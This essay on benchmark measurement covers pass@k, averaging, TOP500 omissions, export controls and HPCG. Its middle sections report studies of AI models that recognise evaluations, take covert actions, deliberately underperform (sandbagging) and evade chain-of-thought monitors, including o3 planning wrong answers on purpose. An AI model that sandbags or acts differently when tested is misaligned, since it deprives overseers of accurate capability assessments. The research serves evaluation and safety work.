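An average over many tasks doesn't show whether a model fails the same tasks every time or fails every task some of the time. Suppose one model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while a second solves every task half the time. Both score 50% on a single try. If each model gets ten tries per task and needs only one success, the first still scores 50%, and the second scores 99.9%. If all ten tries must succeed, the second model's score falls to 0.1%.

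In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between occasional and consistent success on easy questions. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, wrote 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and all five reached 100% when one success in four was enough. When they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and all the variants in a group, they averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

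A small error rate can cause such a drop. If a model gets each answer right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. However, 73% of the errors involved looking at pictures, so they were not spread evenly.

These figures do not show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of five leading models had got it wrong in four tries and a failure would look absurd to the public. This selection makes the models look worse, much as a developer might make its model look better by choosing a favorable benchmark. Comparing one try with many is still informative because both results use the same questions. Google's own models gained no visible advantage from the design. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas,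 2026) points out that the highest consistency score, 92.4%, went to a competitor's model.

The choice of score can also change which model ranks higher. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that ranking models by their worst results gave a different order from ranking them by the mean, and recommended publishing both.

### Why attackers need only one success

A company that wants a model to process insurance claims needs it to be consistently right. If the model makes an error in one claim out of a hundred, somebody has to find that claim, and may need to check them all. An attacker trying to break into a computer needs only one attempt to succeed. If one try in a hundred works, 500 tries give a 99.3% chance of at least one success.

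Repeated tries also help with long tasks. A model that completes each step of a ten-step attack 90% of the time completes the whole attack only 35% of the time, and an evaluation that allows one attempt at the whole attack would report that figure. If the attacker can see when a step has failed and can try each step up to three times, the success rate rises to (1 − 0.1³)^10 = 99%.

Success over many attempts is the right measure only if the attacker can recognize a success and loses little from a failure. A tester should check both conditions for each kind of harm. A hacker usually knows when a password works, but failed logins can alert the defenders. Someone trying to grow a dangerous virus might need weeks for each attempt and might not know why it failed, so success on a single try is closer to the right measure. McFadyen and colleagues tested models both with and without telling them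 whether an answer was correct, and on some benchmarks this feedback made a large difference. A score from a test with feedback overstates the danger when a real attacker would get no feedback.

For safeguards the roles are reversed, since the developer needs to succeed every time. If a model refuses 99% of the wordings of a harmful request, an attacker who tries one wording has a 1% chance of getting an answer, but an attacker who tries 100 has a 63% chance if the refusals are independent.

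### Arithmetic and geometric means

Most benchmarks combine several tests into one score, and the way they do so can decide the result. Suppose a computer scores 100 on each of ten programs, and a new compiler raises one score to 900. The arithmetic mean (the sum divided by ten) rises from 100 to 180, or 80%. The geometric mean (the tenth root of the product) rises from 100 to about 125, or 25%. SPEC uses the geometric mean, which limited how much the inflated matrix300 score raised the overall score.

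SPEC chose the geometric mean mainly because its scores are ratios to the speed of a reference machine, and the arithmetic mean of ratios depends on which machine that is. Suppose computer Y is twice as fast as computer X on one program and half as fast on another. If X is the reference, Y scores 2 and 0.5, for an arithmetic mean of 1.25. If Y is the reference, X scores 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, so each computer appears to be 25% faster than the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases because the reference cancels out.

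*Emerging trends* (Church and Alonso, 2024) retells a 2021 talk by John Mashey, who helped create SPEC, and argues that AI researchers should learn from it. With SPEC's ratios, we can say that processors became about 50,000 times as fast in 40 years, doubling about every two and a half years. Nobody can give a comparable figure for how much the quality of AI models has improved. Church and Alonso suggest dividing each AI score by the human score on the same task and taking the geometric mean of these ratios.

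The proposal has some drawbacks. If people get 95% on a task, no model can score more than 1.05 times as much. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, and models often score zero on hard tasks. Church and Alonso mention adding a small constant to avoid this, but then the result depends on the constant. The geometric mean also gives a rise from 1% to 2% the same weight as a rise from 50% to 100%.

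### The SuperGLUE result that depended on one task

In the talk, Mashey looked at SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. The model at the top of its leaderboard, ERNIE 3.0, had a higher average score than people. The paper about the model reminded Mashey of a "1980s performance brief", with many benchmarks and comparisons wherever the company could find them.

Mashey noticed that the average mixed tasks scored by accuracy, the share of correct answers, with tasks scored by F1. F1 combines the share of correct items a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct, so a point of F1 isn't equivalent to a point of accuracy. People also did better than the model on four of the eight tasks. The human score on one task was an extreme outlier, and when Mashey left that task out, people had the higher average.

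With eight tasks, a 10-point lead on one adds 1.25 points to the difference between the averages, enough to cancel a 2.5-point deficit on each of four others. The headline that machines had overtaken people at understanding language therefore depended on a single task, and on the human score for that task being right.

Church and Alonso repeated the calculation with the geometric mean of the ratios to human performance. The model still came out ahead with the odd task and behind without it. A geometric mean limits the effect of an extreme score, but that effect can still decide the outcome when two competitors are this close. Recalculating the average with each task left out in turn is a better safeguard. It takes a few minutes, and if the winner changes, the average does not support a claim about which competitor is better. Church and Alonso would then want someone to find out why the tasks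 disagree, because a split result usually means that different users should choose different systems.

### Averages when one dangerous ability is enough

An average assumes that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. That is sensible for a computer that will run many programs. For dangerous abilities it is usually wrong, since a model that can help somebody start an epidemic is no safer for being bad at hacking. Consider two models with these success rates in five areas:

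| Model | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 90% | 26% | 16% | 90% |
| B | 30% in all five | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Both means rank model B as more dangerous. The geometric mean does so by a wider margin because it limits the influence of a single very high score, which is the result that matters most in a risk evaluation.

The highest score is a better summary, but luck tends to inflate it. If a model's true success rate is 50% in each of ten areas and every test has 50 tasks, the highest of the ten results will average about 61% through luck alone. The same effect raised the top score among many equal variants on Chatbot Arena. A tester can correct for this by repeating the test in the highest-scoring area with new tasks. Scores from different areas are also hard to compare, since 60% on hacking tasks and 60% on biology questions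 do not represent equal danger. It makes more sense to compare each result with a threshold for its own area, as OpenAI's framework does, and to publish the results separately.

Within one area, the lowest score may matter most. An attack usually needs several abilities, and it fails if both the attacker and the model lack one of them. For each route to the harm, a tester can leave out the steps the attacker could manage without help, take the model's lowest score on the remaining steps, and then look for the route where that score is highest. Suppose a model scores 90%, 90% and 5% on the three steps of one route, and 40% on all three steps of another. If the attacker needs help with every step, the second route is more dangerous, although the model's mean score is higher on the first.

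## Results that are missing or too low

Tuning, contamination and selective reporting distort published results. The TOP500 is also missing results, because it ranks only machines whose owners run LINPACK and submit the result. If the owner of a faster machine doesn't submit a score, every slower machine on the list ranks higher than it should. A machine's true rank may therefore be lower than its listed rank, but not higher. The editors can't correct this by checking the entries they receive.

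### Machines that stay off the list

Some results are missing because intelligence agencies rarely disclose which computers they own, although El Capitan's laboratory publishes the machine's speed despite using it for classified work on nuclear weapons. Other owners choose not to submit results. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* gives as examples NCSA, which kept Blue Waters off the Top500, and the Chinese national laboratories. It adds that such sites may still run the test privately to check a new system.

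Because China did not enter some of its machines in the TOP500, the wrong machine is probably credited as the first to reach an exaflop/s (10^18 flop/s) on LINPACK. In 2021 the analyst David Kahaner described two Chinese systems that had passed that speed. One of them, Sunway OceanLight in Qingdao, had reportedly reached about 1.05 exaflop/s that March, more than a year before Frontier became the first exascale machine on the list in May 2022. Although OceanLight is missing from the list, a simulation that ran on about 42 million of its cores won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize, a yearly award for large scientific computations. In November 2025 China was still "known to have several" machines of this class that it did not enter, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025).

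One likely reason is that entering the TOP500 had become dangerous. At a conference in Hamburg in June 2026, James Lin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University showed a slide that matched Chinese entries on the TOP500 with Chinese institutions on the Entity List, the US government's register of organizations that American companies may not supply without a licence. Lockwood (2026), in *ISC'26 recap*, concludes that the United States had in effect turned the ranking into a "hitlist". The match doesn't prove that, because the US government would notice a country's largest computing centres with or without a ranking, but it gave any director who saw it good reason not to enter.

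The Shenzhen centre had less to lose because the US Commerce Department had put it on the Entity List in April 2021, five years before LineShine took first place, and the machine uses Chinese-designed processors. According to Lockwood, Lin's message was that the American bans no longer mattered. But Lockwood also heard that the designers had to fight Chinese officials for permission to enter, and Dongarra was told in China that they felt free to submit the machine because it had no government funding.

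Sources disagree about how long China was absent from the TOP500. Reuters dates the withdrawal to 2023, while Lockwood speaks of a ten-year absence. The difference may arise because the largest Chinese centres stopped entering new machines years before smaller owners did. The November 2019 list had 228 Chinese systems, more than any other country's. In November 2026 there were 18, against 163 from the United States, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). China's count fell by over 90% during a period in which it built several of the fastest supercomputers in the world, so the list can't be used as a census.

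### AI clusters and the fewest new systems on record

The largest gap today is machines built for AI. Reuters reports that most cloud and AI companies don't enter theirs in the TOP500, with exceptions such as Microsoft's Eagle, which ranked seventh in June 2026. A full LINPACK run would also cost these companies more than it could earn them. If half a million chips could each earn $3 an hour, ten hours of preparation and testing would cost $15 million in lost revenue, and customers who rent computing time for AI don't ask for the result. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes running the test as now a distraction for owners of private clusters.

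Electrical power is a rough measure of a system's size. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) estimates 946 megawatts for the computing equipment at xAI's Colossus 2, about 22 times as much.

Colossus 2 would not necessarily win. LINPACK requires 64-bit arithmetic, and makers of AI chips have been cutting the circuits for it to make room for the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. Nvidia's B200 chip has a 64-bit peak of about 37 teraflop/s, but the later B300 has a peak of only about 1.3. A cluster of half a million chips would account for roughly 946 megawatts. With B200s, it would have a peak of 18.5 exaflop/s, nearly seven times LineShine's. With B300s, it would have a peak of 0.65 exaflop/s, less than a quarter of LineShine's. Jimmy Goodrich of the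 University of California told Reuters that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if the big cloud companies entered. That may be true if they entered clusters of older chips, but clusters of the newest chips, which include some of the most expensive computers ever built, would rank below a university's computer.

The November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest ever "by a wide margin" (TOP500, 2026), down from 45 a year earlier. At 27 per edition, replacing all 500 machines would take more than nine years. The combined speed of the list rose by only 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaflop/s. Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), a Chinese news report, sets these figures side by side and relays the organizers' explanation from the magazine Network World. They think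 growth has moved to AI factories, and from capability systems, which devote the whole machine to one huge problem, to capacity systems, which run many jobs at once.

The explanation is plausible, but the list cannot confirm it, because the machines that would prove it are missing. Since reporting is voluntary, the statistics look the same whether owners buy fewer machines or report fewer. In November 2025, Strohmaier said of the slowdown that "we don't have proof of what is actually the reason", as quoted by Lockwood (2025), in *SC'25 recap*. Scientific centres may also be keeping their machines longer because new chips improve more slowly, or they may want new ones and be unable to get them. Lockwood favours the last explanation for Nvidia's recent chips, which go to AI companies first.

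Researchers can partly fill such gaps with evidence that owners don't control. Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images and building permits. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) likewise collected public reports instead of waiting for test results, and found that xAI's first Colossus was more powerful than El Capitan. These methods measure buildings and chips, but provide little information about how well the chips work together.

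### Export limits on theoretical speed

Chinese centres had to guess whether a high score would bring restrictions. For American manufacturers it was a written rule. From the early 1990s the US government limited computer exports according to a machine's composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For a single processor, the calculation was

theoretical performance = R × (1/3 + W/96)

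where R is the number of operations the processor could in theory do per second, in millions, and W is the word length, the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A 64-bit processor counted in full and a 32-bit one at two thirds. In a machine with many processors, later ones counted for less, to allow for the time they would lose in communicating. With fast links and separate memories, the discount factor fell from 0.75 for the second processor to 0.30 for any beyond the 256th. A machine with 512 processors therefore counted as about 207.

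From 1996 the limits depended on the buyer's country. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, they rose as follows:

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit doubled about every 16 months on average, not far from the pace at which TOP500 machines were speeding up. It had to rise because computers that were exotic when officials wrote a rule were soon for sale in ordinary shops. By 2000, a fast desktop computer exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS limit that military buyers in the same countries had at first faced. Manufacturers lobbied for each increase, arguing that a ban on something foreigners could buy elsewhere lost them sales and protected nobody.

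In *Building on the Basics*, a study for the US government, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) looked for two levels of performance. The first was the most computing power a foreign buyer could get whatever the United States did. The second was the least that would make an important difference to a military project, such as designing a submarine. An export limit makes sense only if it lies between the two. Once the first level passes the second, a limit can no longer keep foreign buyers from getting the computing power that matters for the project. Developers who set capability thresholds for AI models similarly need to ask what an attacker could already do with models that anyone can download.

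Critics criticized the measure as well as the limits. The US General Accounting Office (2000), in *Export Controls*, called the system ineffective because it rated machines individually, while a buyer could link many small computers, each below the limit, into a large one. Like any peak speed, MTOPS was also a poor guide to how fast a machine would run a given program.

In 2006 the government switched to a simpler measure, adjusted peak performance. It adds up the processors' peak speeds in 64-bit arithmetic, multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, and is expressed in weighted teraflops. The first limit, 0.75, corresponded to a peak of 2.5 teraflop/s for a machine with ordinary processors, roughly enough to place near the bottom of the TOP500 at the time. By the early 2020s the limit was 70. But the measure ignored all arithmetic below 64 bits, so it came to miss nearly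 all the performance of AI hardware. A B300 would count as 0.3 × 1.3, or about 0.4 weighted teraflops. To restrict AI chips in October 2022, the government had to write a separate rule that also counts low-precision operations.

A big advantage of using theoretical performance for export controls was that exporters couldn't lower it by running a test badly, because officials calculated it from the computer's design. An exporter could have deliberately lowered a LINPACK score by using poor settings and leaving half the processors idle.

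Manufacturers could still change the design. The 2022 rule applied to chips that exceeded one limit on arithmetic speed and another on the speed of their links to other chips, 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks the company offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second. The US government dropped the condition about links a year later. The A800 was the reverse of benchmark-specific tuning, because engineers lowered the number that counted and left most of the useful performance in place. But the A800's links really were slower, whereas an AI model that scores low on a test may still have its full capability, which a user could bring out by prompting it differently.

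Even under these rules, companies wanted their computers to look fast. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 by surrounding it with tanks and boasting that the US government classed it as a weapon.

AI law's counterpart to theoretical performance is the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A model cannot lower this figure by answering questions badly. But the link between training computation and ability keeps shifting. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 operations would take about 4 × 10^23 three years later. A limit on training computation would therefore have to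 come down to keep covering the same ability, whereas export limits had to go up to stay sensible.

### Testers who get too little out of a model

A high score on a dangerous ability can delay an AI model's release, so the developer, like the exporter, has an interest in a low score. The tests measure performance, which can fall short of the model's ability for many reasons. The most ordinary reason is weak elicitation, such as poor tools or too few attempts.

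A score can be far below what a model is capable of. In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tasks on which the leading models did badly. Glazunov and Brand (2024), two security researchers at Google, thought the test setup had caused the low scores. Their *Project Naptime* describes giving models room to reason, up to 20 attempts, and the kind of tools a human specialist would use, such as a debugger. The best score on one group of tasks rose from 0.05 to 1.00, which means that a model solved every task within 20 attempts. On a harder group, the best score rose from 0.24 to 0.76. Some of this gain comes from counting only the best of 20 attempts, but an attacker would count that way too.

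An organization that tests its own models may also stop looking for better results once it has a respectable one. For *Evaluating AI Cyber Capabilities with Crowdsourced Elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) of the nonprofit Palisade Research helped open two public hacking competitions to AI systems, with prize money for the best. In the first, the strongest AI teams solved 19 of the 20 challenges and finished in the top 5% of all teams. In the second, the best AI team finished in the top 10%. The prizes totaled $7,500, far less than a professional evaluation costs. The entrants had a strong incentive to push the models as far as they could, which a developer's own staff may not have. Public competitions would be a bad way to test biological weapons capabilities, however, because the methods that worked would be dangerous to share.

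Testers can quantify the part of the uncertainty that comes from bad luck. If a model has probability p of succeeding at a task on each independent attempt, the probability that it fails all n attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the highest success rate that n failures leave plausible. After 50 failures, the model could still have a success rate of 6%, and at that rate an attacker with 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. But the calculation assumes that the tester's attempts were like the attacker's and that the model behaved in the test as it would elsewhere.

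### Models that recognise a test

The second assumption is becoming less safe. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 conversations and task records from 61 sources, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models to estimate the probability that each was a test. They scored the answers by the chance that a randomly chosen test received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, scored 0.83, and human judges scored 0.92.

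The models in that experiment answered a direct question about testing, but models sometimes raise the matter themselves. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed patterns of activity inside the model that were associated with recognizing a test, it misbehaved more often on some tests. This is better evidence than the remarks alone because it suggests that recognizing a test was partly responsible for the model's good behavior.

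OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organization that tests models for deceptive behaviour, met the same problem when they tried to train such behaviour away. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that training reduced the rate at which o3 took covert actions against its instructions from 13% to 0.4% across a broad set of tests. Training also made the model mention more often that it might be in a test. The researchers found that such thoughts made covert actions less likely, so some of the improvement may exist only in tests. In early 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model commented on being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

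These studies are mostly about models' behaviour rather than their capabilities. A model that recognises a hacking task as a test has no obvious reason to perform worse, and may perform better if it thinks attacking the targets will do no harm. Recognising a test lowers a capability score mainly when the model refuses a test task that it would perform for a persuasive user, or when its training or instructions link high scores to bad consequences.

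### Deliberate underperformance

Researchers call it sandbagging when a model scores below its ability because of what a high score would lead to. Testers can check for this by keeping the questions the same, changing the apparent consequences, and seeing whether the score falls. They can use the term without deciding whether the model has intentions in a human sense.

Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024), also at Apollo, ran such a check for *Frontier Models Are Capable of In-Context Scheming*. They gave models multiplication problems and varied whether the material available to the model indicated that a high score was welcome or that it would have consequences the model might want to avoid.

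| Model | High score welcome | High score unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 34% |
| o1 | 82% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 20% |

OpenAI's *Detecting and Reducing Scheming in AI Models* (2025) reports that on a chemistry test, o3's written reasoning included a plan to get some answers wrong on purpose, though nobody had asked it to do badly. The situation was artificial, and the material all but stated the reason to underperform, which real evaluations seldom do. But developers publish their capability thresholds and the consequences of reaching them, and newer models have that text in their training data.

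Written reasoning revealed the plan in that case, but testers cannot count on it. In *LLMs Can Covertly Sandbag on Capability Evaluations Against Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Li, Phuong and Siegel (2025) instructed models to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities without being noticed, and had a second model check their reasoning. They report that the second model missed 16% to 36% of the successful attempts, depending on the models.

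The most thorough test of detection so far is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, some of which hid part of their ability under certain conditions. Another team tried to find out which ones but could not do so reliably. Comparing scores and reading answers failed because the underperforming models imitated a weaker model convincingly, including by making plausible mistakes. Examining the models' internal activity looked more promising. Giving a model a little training on the task worked best, and a single correct example was enough to bring back the hidden ability. But the training also raised the scores of some models that were not hiding ability, so it was a poor way to identify those that were.

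That last problem matters more for assigning blame than for assessing risk. A tester who wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know why it scored low. If training on one example raises an honest model's score, an attacker who can train the model could raise it the same way, so the higher score is the right one for any model with public weights. If the developer keeps the weights private and offers no way to train the model, the higher score overstates what outsiders can get from it, and the tester has to estimate by how much.

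### Models that stay inside the company

Public AI leaderboards also have missing entries. They show only the models that companies have released or chosen to enter, so the best public score is a lower bound on what the best model can do. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reports that both companies hold models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only.

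OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. This last point matters for evaluation because most testing rules were developed around a model's release, but a company can use an unreleased model for months to write its software and do its research. During that time, the model can cause accidental harm or be stolen. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

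The Axios report relies largely on employees, who disagree, and outsiders cannot use it to measure the gap between internal and public models. OceanLight appeared in scientific papers, but an internal model may be visible only through a company's pace of work, unless the company gives outside evaluators access, as both companies have begun to do.

### Guarding against scores that are too low

Except where export controls applied, computer makers were almost always tempted to score high. Frozen source code, bans on benchmark specials and the requirement to publish only measured speeds therefore all guard against inflated scores, and none would have caught a manufacturer that deliberately ran its own machine slowly. LINPACK's accuracy check has the same limitation, since it catches answers that look right but are wrong. An evaluator can just as easily confirm that a model's answer to a biology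 question is wrong, but that doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly.

Emissions testing is a closer precedent, because car makers want a low result. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised the laboratory test and fully turned on the exhaust controls only during it. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in 2015 that some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. A stricter laboratory test would have made little difference. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board, and the EU began requiring road tests for new models in 2017.

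An AI developer can do something similar by comparing test results with what the model does in ordinary use. If a model fails to find weaknesses in practice programs but regularly finds comparable ones for paying security companies, the test result is too low. This comparison works well for abilities with many legitimate users, but it is less useful for biological weapons, where there are few legitimate requests to examine, and for unreleased models, where the only records come from the developer's own staff.

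Testers can also predict a score and investigate when the result falls short. Scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together, so a tester can estimate a model's hacking score from its results in programming and mathematics. If the prediction is 60% and the model scores 30%, the gap needs an explanation, which may be harmless, such as a refusal or a broken tool. This method catches a model that holds back on one subject. It would miss a model that holds back on everything, but the developer would notice that quickly because the model would be hard to sell.

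The most direct safeguard is to train a copy of the model for the dangerous task and test that copy. OpenAI did this before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model was trained to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even then it did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both areas. The comparison depends on o3 having been rated correctly, and a determined attacker may train the model better. SPEC's rules would have disqualified this kind of training as tuning for the benchmark, but in a test for dangerous capabilities it makes a low score much more convincing.

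## Adding or replacing benchmarks

When a benchmark no longer predicts useful work, the most direct remedy is to introduce a better one. Supercomputing researchers have introduced several since the early 2000s, but a machine's place on the TOP500 still depends on its HPL score. AI researchers replace their benchmarks every year or two, usually because the best models already score near the maximum.

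### Tests that run alongside HPL

HPC Challenge, a suite from the early 2000s, combines HPL with six other tests. Four time dense matrix multiplication, reading and writing long rows of numbers, Fourier transforms, and rearranging a matrix spread over the whole machine. A fifth measures the network's delay and capacity. The sixth, RandomAccess, changes numbers at random places in memory and does almost no arithmetic. Every machine in the HPC Challenge archive has a baseline run, which may use only compiler settings that the supplier documents and supports. It may also have an optimized run, so readers can see how much the extra effort gained. An engineer who knows which operation limits a program can look up the result for that test. But the suite has no overall score, so newspapers and politicians had no winner to talk about, which is probably why it remained a tool for specialists.

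Graph500, which began in 2010, measures how fast a machine searches a network of connected points, such as linked web pages or people who know each other. The program starts at one point, visits its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. The score is the number of connections it follows per second. Japan's Fugaku led the list for years. In November 2025 a cluster of Nvidia chips at the cloud company CoreWeave took first place, so owners of AI clusters do enter rankings when they see a benefit.

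The Green500 has ranked machines since 2007 by HPL speed per watt of electrical power. The June 2026 leader, KAIROS in Toulouse, performed 73.3 billion operations per second per watt but ranked 445th on the main list, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). Efficiency falls slightly with size among machines built from the same parts, so smaller ones have an advantage. Because the Green500 still uses HPL, a machine like TaihuLight can also gain from having little memory.

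HPL-MxP, which began in 2019 as HPL-AI, allows the low-precision shortcut that HPL forbids if the program then corrects the answer until it is as accurate as a 64-bit solution. For example, a calculator that keeps only one significant digit when it divides would first solve 3x = 1 as x = 0.3. The exact product of 3 and 0.3 is 0.9, which is 0.1 too low, and dividing that error by 3 gives a correction of 0.03. The answer is now 0.33, and the next round makes it 0.333. With n equations, the first solution takes about n³ operations and each correction only about n², so nearly all the work can run on the fast low-precision units that chip makers build for AI.

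HPL-MxP's score uses HPL's operation count, so it shows how much the shortcut speeds up the same job. El Capitan runs 9.6 times as fast, and CHIE-4, a machine with Nvidia B200 chips at the Japanese company SoftBank, runs 24.4 times as fast. But HPL-MxP still tests how fast a machine solves dense systems of linear equations, and it does not train or run an AI model.

### Why Dongarra and Heroux proposed HPCG

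HPCG was the most serious attempt to correct HPL's bias towards arithmetic. Michael Heroux of Sandia National Laboratories and Jack Dongarra presented it in June 2013 at a conference in Leipzig. The Register (2013) wrote that the most successful benchmarks "usually overstay their welcome" and that LINPACK's own experts were among those proposing an alternative.

Dongarra and Heroux set two requirements for a new test. It had to rank machines in the same order as their performance on real applications, and any change that improved the score also had to improve that performance. They thought HPL was failing the second requirement too. They warned that the quickest way to reach an exaflop/s on HPL might be to build a machine that was very unattractive for real work.

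They considered existing tests of sparse equations. The NAS Parallel Benchmarks included one, but its matrix had nonzero entries in random places, which led programmers to divide the work among processors in a way that no physical problem would call for. The Iterative Solver Benchmark used realistic matrices but did not deal with large parallel machines.

### The conjugate gradient method

HPCG's equations describe how heat spreads through a solid block. The program lays a three-dimensional grid over the block, with one unknown temperature at each point. Each equation relates a point's temperature to those of its 26 neighbours in the surrounding cube, so each row of the matrix has at most 27 nonzero entries. *HPCG Technical Specification* (Heroux, Dongarra and Luszczek, 2013) gives the example of a grid of 280 by 320 by 540 points, which produces 48 million equations and 1.3 billion nonzero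 entries. A dense matrix of the same size would have 2.3 quadrillion nonzero entries.

Elimination, the method HPL uses, would fill many of the empty places with new numbers. The conjugate gradient method leaves the matrix alone and improves a guess step by step. It keeps a current guess x, a residual r = b − Ax, which shows how far each equation is from holding, and a search direction p. Without the preconditioner described below, each round does the following:

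1. Calculate Ap, the matrix times the direction.
2. Calculate the step length α = (r·r) / (p·Ap), where a dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.
3. Move the guess to x + αp and reduce the residual to r − αAp.
4. Calculate β, the new r·r divided by the old one, and set the next direction to r + βp.

To solve 4x + y = 1 and x + 3y = 2, the conjugate gradient method can start from a guess of (0, 0). The residual and the first direction are both (1, 2), and multiplying the direction by the matrix of coefficients gives (6, 7). The step length is 5/20 = 0.25, so the guess becomes (0.25, 0.5) and the residual becomes (−0.5, 0.25). The next direction is the new residual plus 0.3125/5 = 0.0625 times the old direction, which is (−0.4375, 0.375). The second step length is 4/11, which takes the guess to the exact answer, (1/11, 7/11). With exact arithmetic, the method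 solves n equations in at most n rounds, and on large physical problems it usually gets close enough in far fewer.

HPCG adds a preconditioner, a quick approximate solution that turns the residual into a better search direction. Its method, symmetric Gauss-Seidel, solves the equations in order, each for its own unknown using the latest values of the others, and then repeats this in reverse. Each step may need the result of the one before. Later versions also repeat the sweep on coarser grids.

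These operations test parts of a machine that HPL hardly touches. The sparse multiplication depends on memory speed, and each processor also needs temperatures from the edge of its neighbours' sections of the grid. For the dot products, every processor adds up its own part, then waits for the combined total. According to Dongarra and Heroux, this waiting can become the biggest obstacle to running a program on more processors. They add that a fast way of combining such totals is often the most important advantage of an expensive supercomputer over an ordinary cluster of similar size.

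### How HPCG detects forbidden shortcuts

Besides compression, HPCG's rules forbid other ways of exploiting its very regular matrix. Almost every row contains the same numbers in the same pattern, so a programmer could build that pattern into the code and never fetch the matrix from memory. The rules therefore require entrants to treat the matrix as irregular, store all its values in full precision and look up the position of each entry. Entrants also may not use the matrix's symmetry to halve the storage. HPCG's *FAQ* allows storage formats that suit many kinds of sparse matrix, but not formats that suit only this one.

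The program checks some of this itself. Before the timed run, it temporarily changes the numbers on the matrix's diagonal so that they take only ten distinct values, all very large. The conjugate gradient method then needs about ten rounds, or about one with the preconditioner, so an entrant's code that takes many more contains an error. Code with the original numbers built in should fail this test, because it would ignore the change. A second check uses two random lists of numbers, x and y. For a symmetric matrix A, x·Ay must equal y·Ax apart from rounding errors, so a larger difference reveals a faulty multiplication.

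HPCG's most useful rule covers changes that trade quality for speed. Entrants may reorder the grid points so that more processors can work at once. On graphics chips, for example, a programmer can divide the points into eight groups in which no two points are neighbours, and update a whole group together. But the method then needs more rounds to reduce the error by the same amount. HPCG first runs its standard version for 50 rounds and records how much the error falls. The entrant's version must match that reduction but gets credit only for the arithmetic in the standard 50 rounds. If it takes 60 rounds, the entrant loses a sixth of its apparent speed. The score therefore reflects progress towards an answer rather than how busy the processors were, which prevents one of the tricks on Bailey's list.

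Entrants must also run for at least 30 minutes and use at least a quarter of the main memory, so that the problem does not fit into the cache. The October specification tightened the June 2013 proposal by counting the time an entrant spent rearranging the matrix.

### The 2026 rankings

The table shows TOP500's June 2026 results for some of the leading machines, with ranks in brackets. CHIE-4's share of peak comes from HPCG's November 2025 results.

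| Machine | HPL (petaflop/s) | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPCG as share of peak | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 (1) | 22.00 (1) | 0.8% | 7.92 (4) |
| El Capitan | 1,809 (2) | 17.41 (2) | 0.6% | 16.7 (1) |
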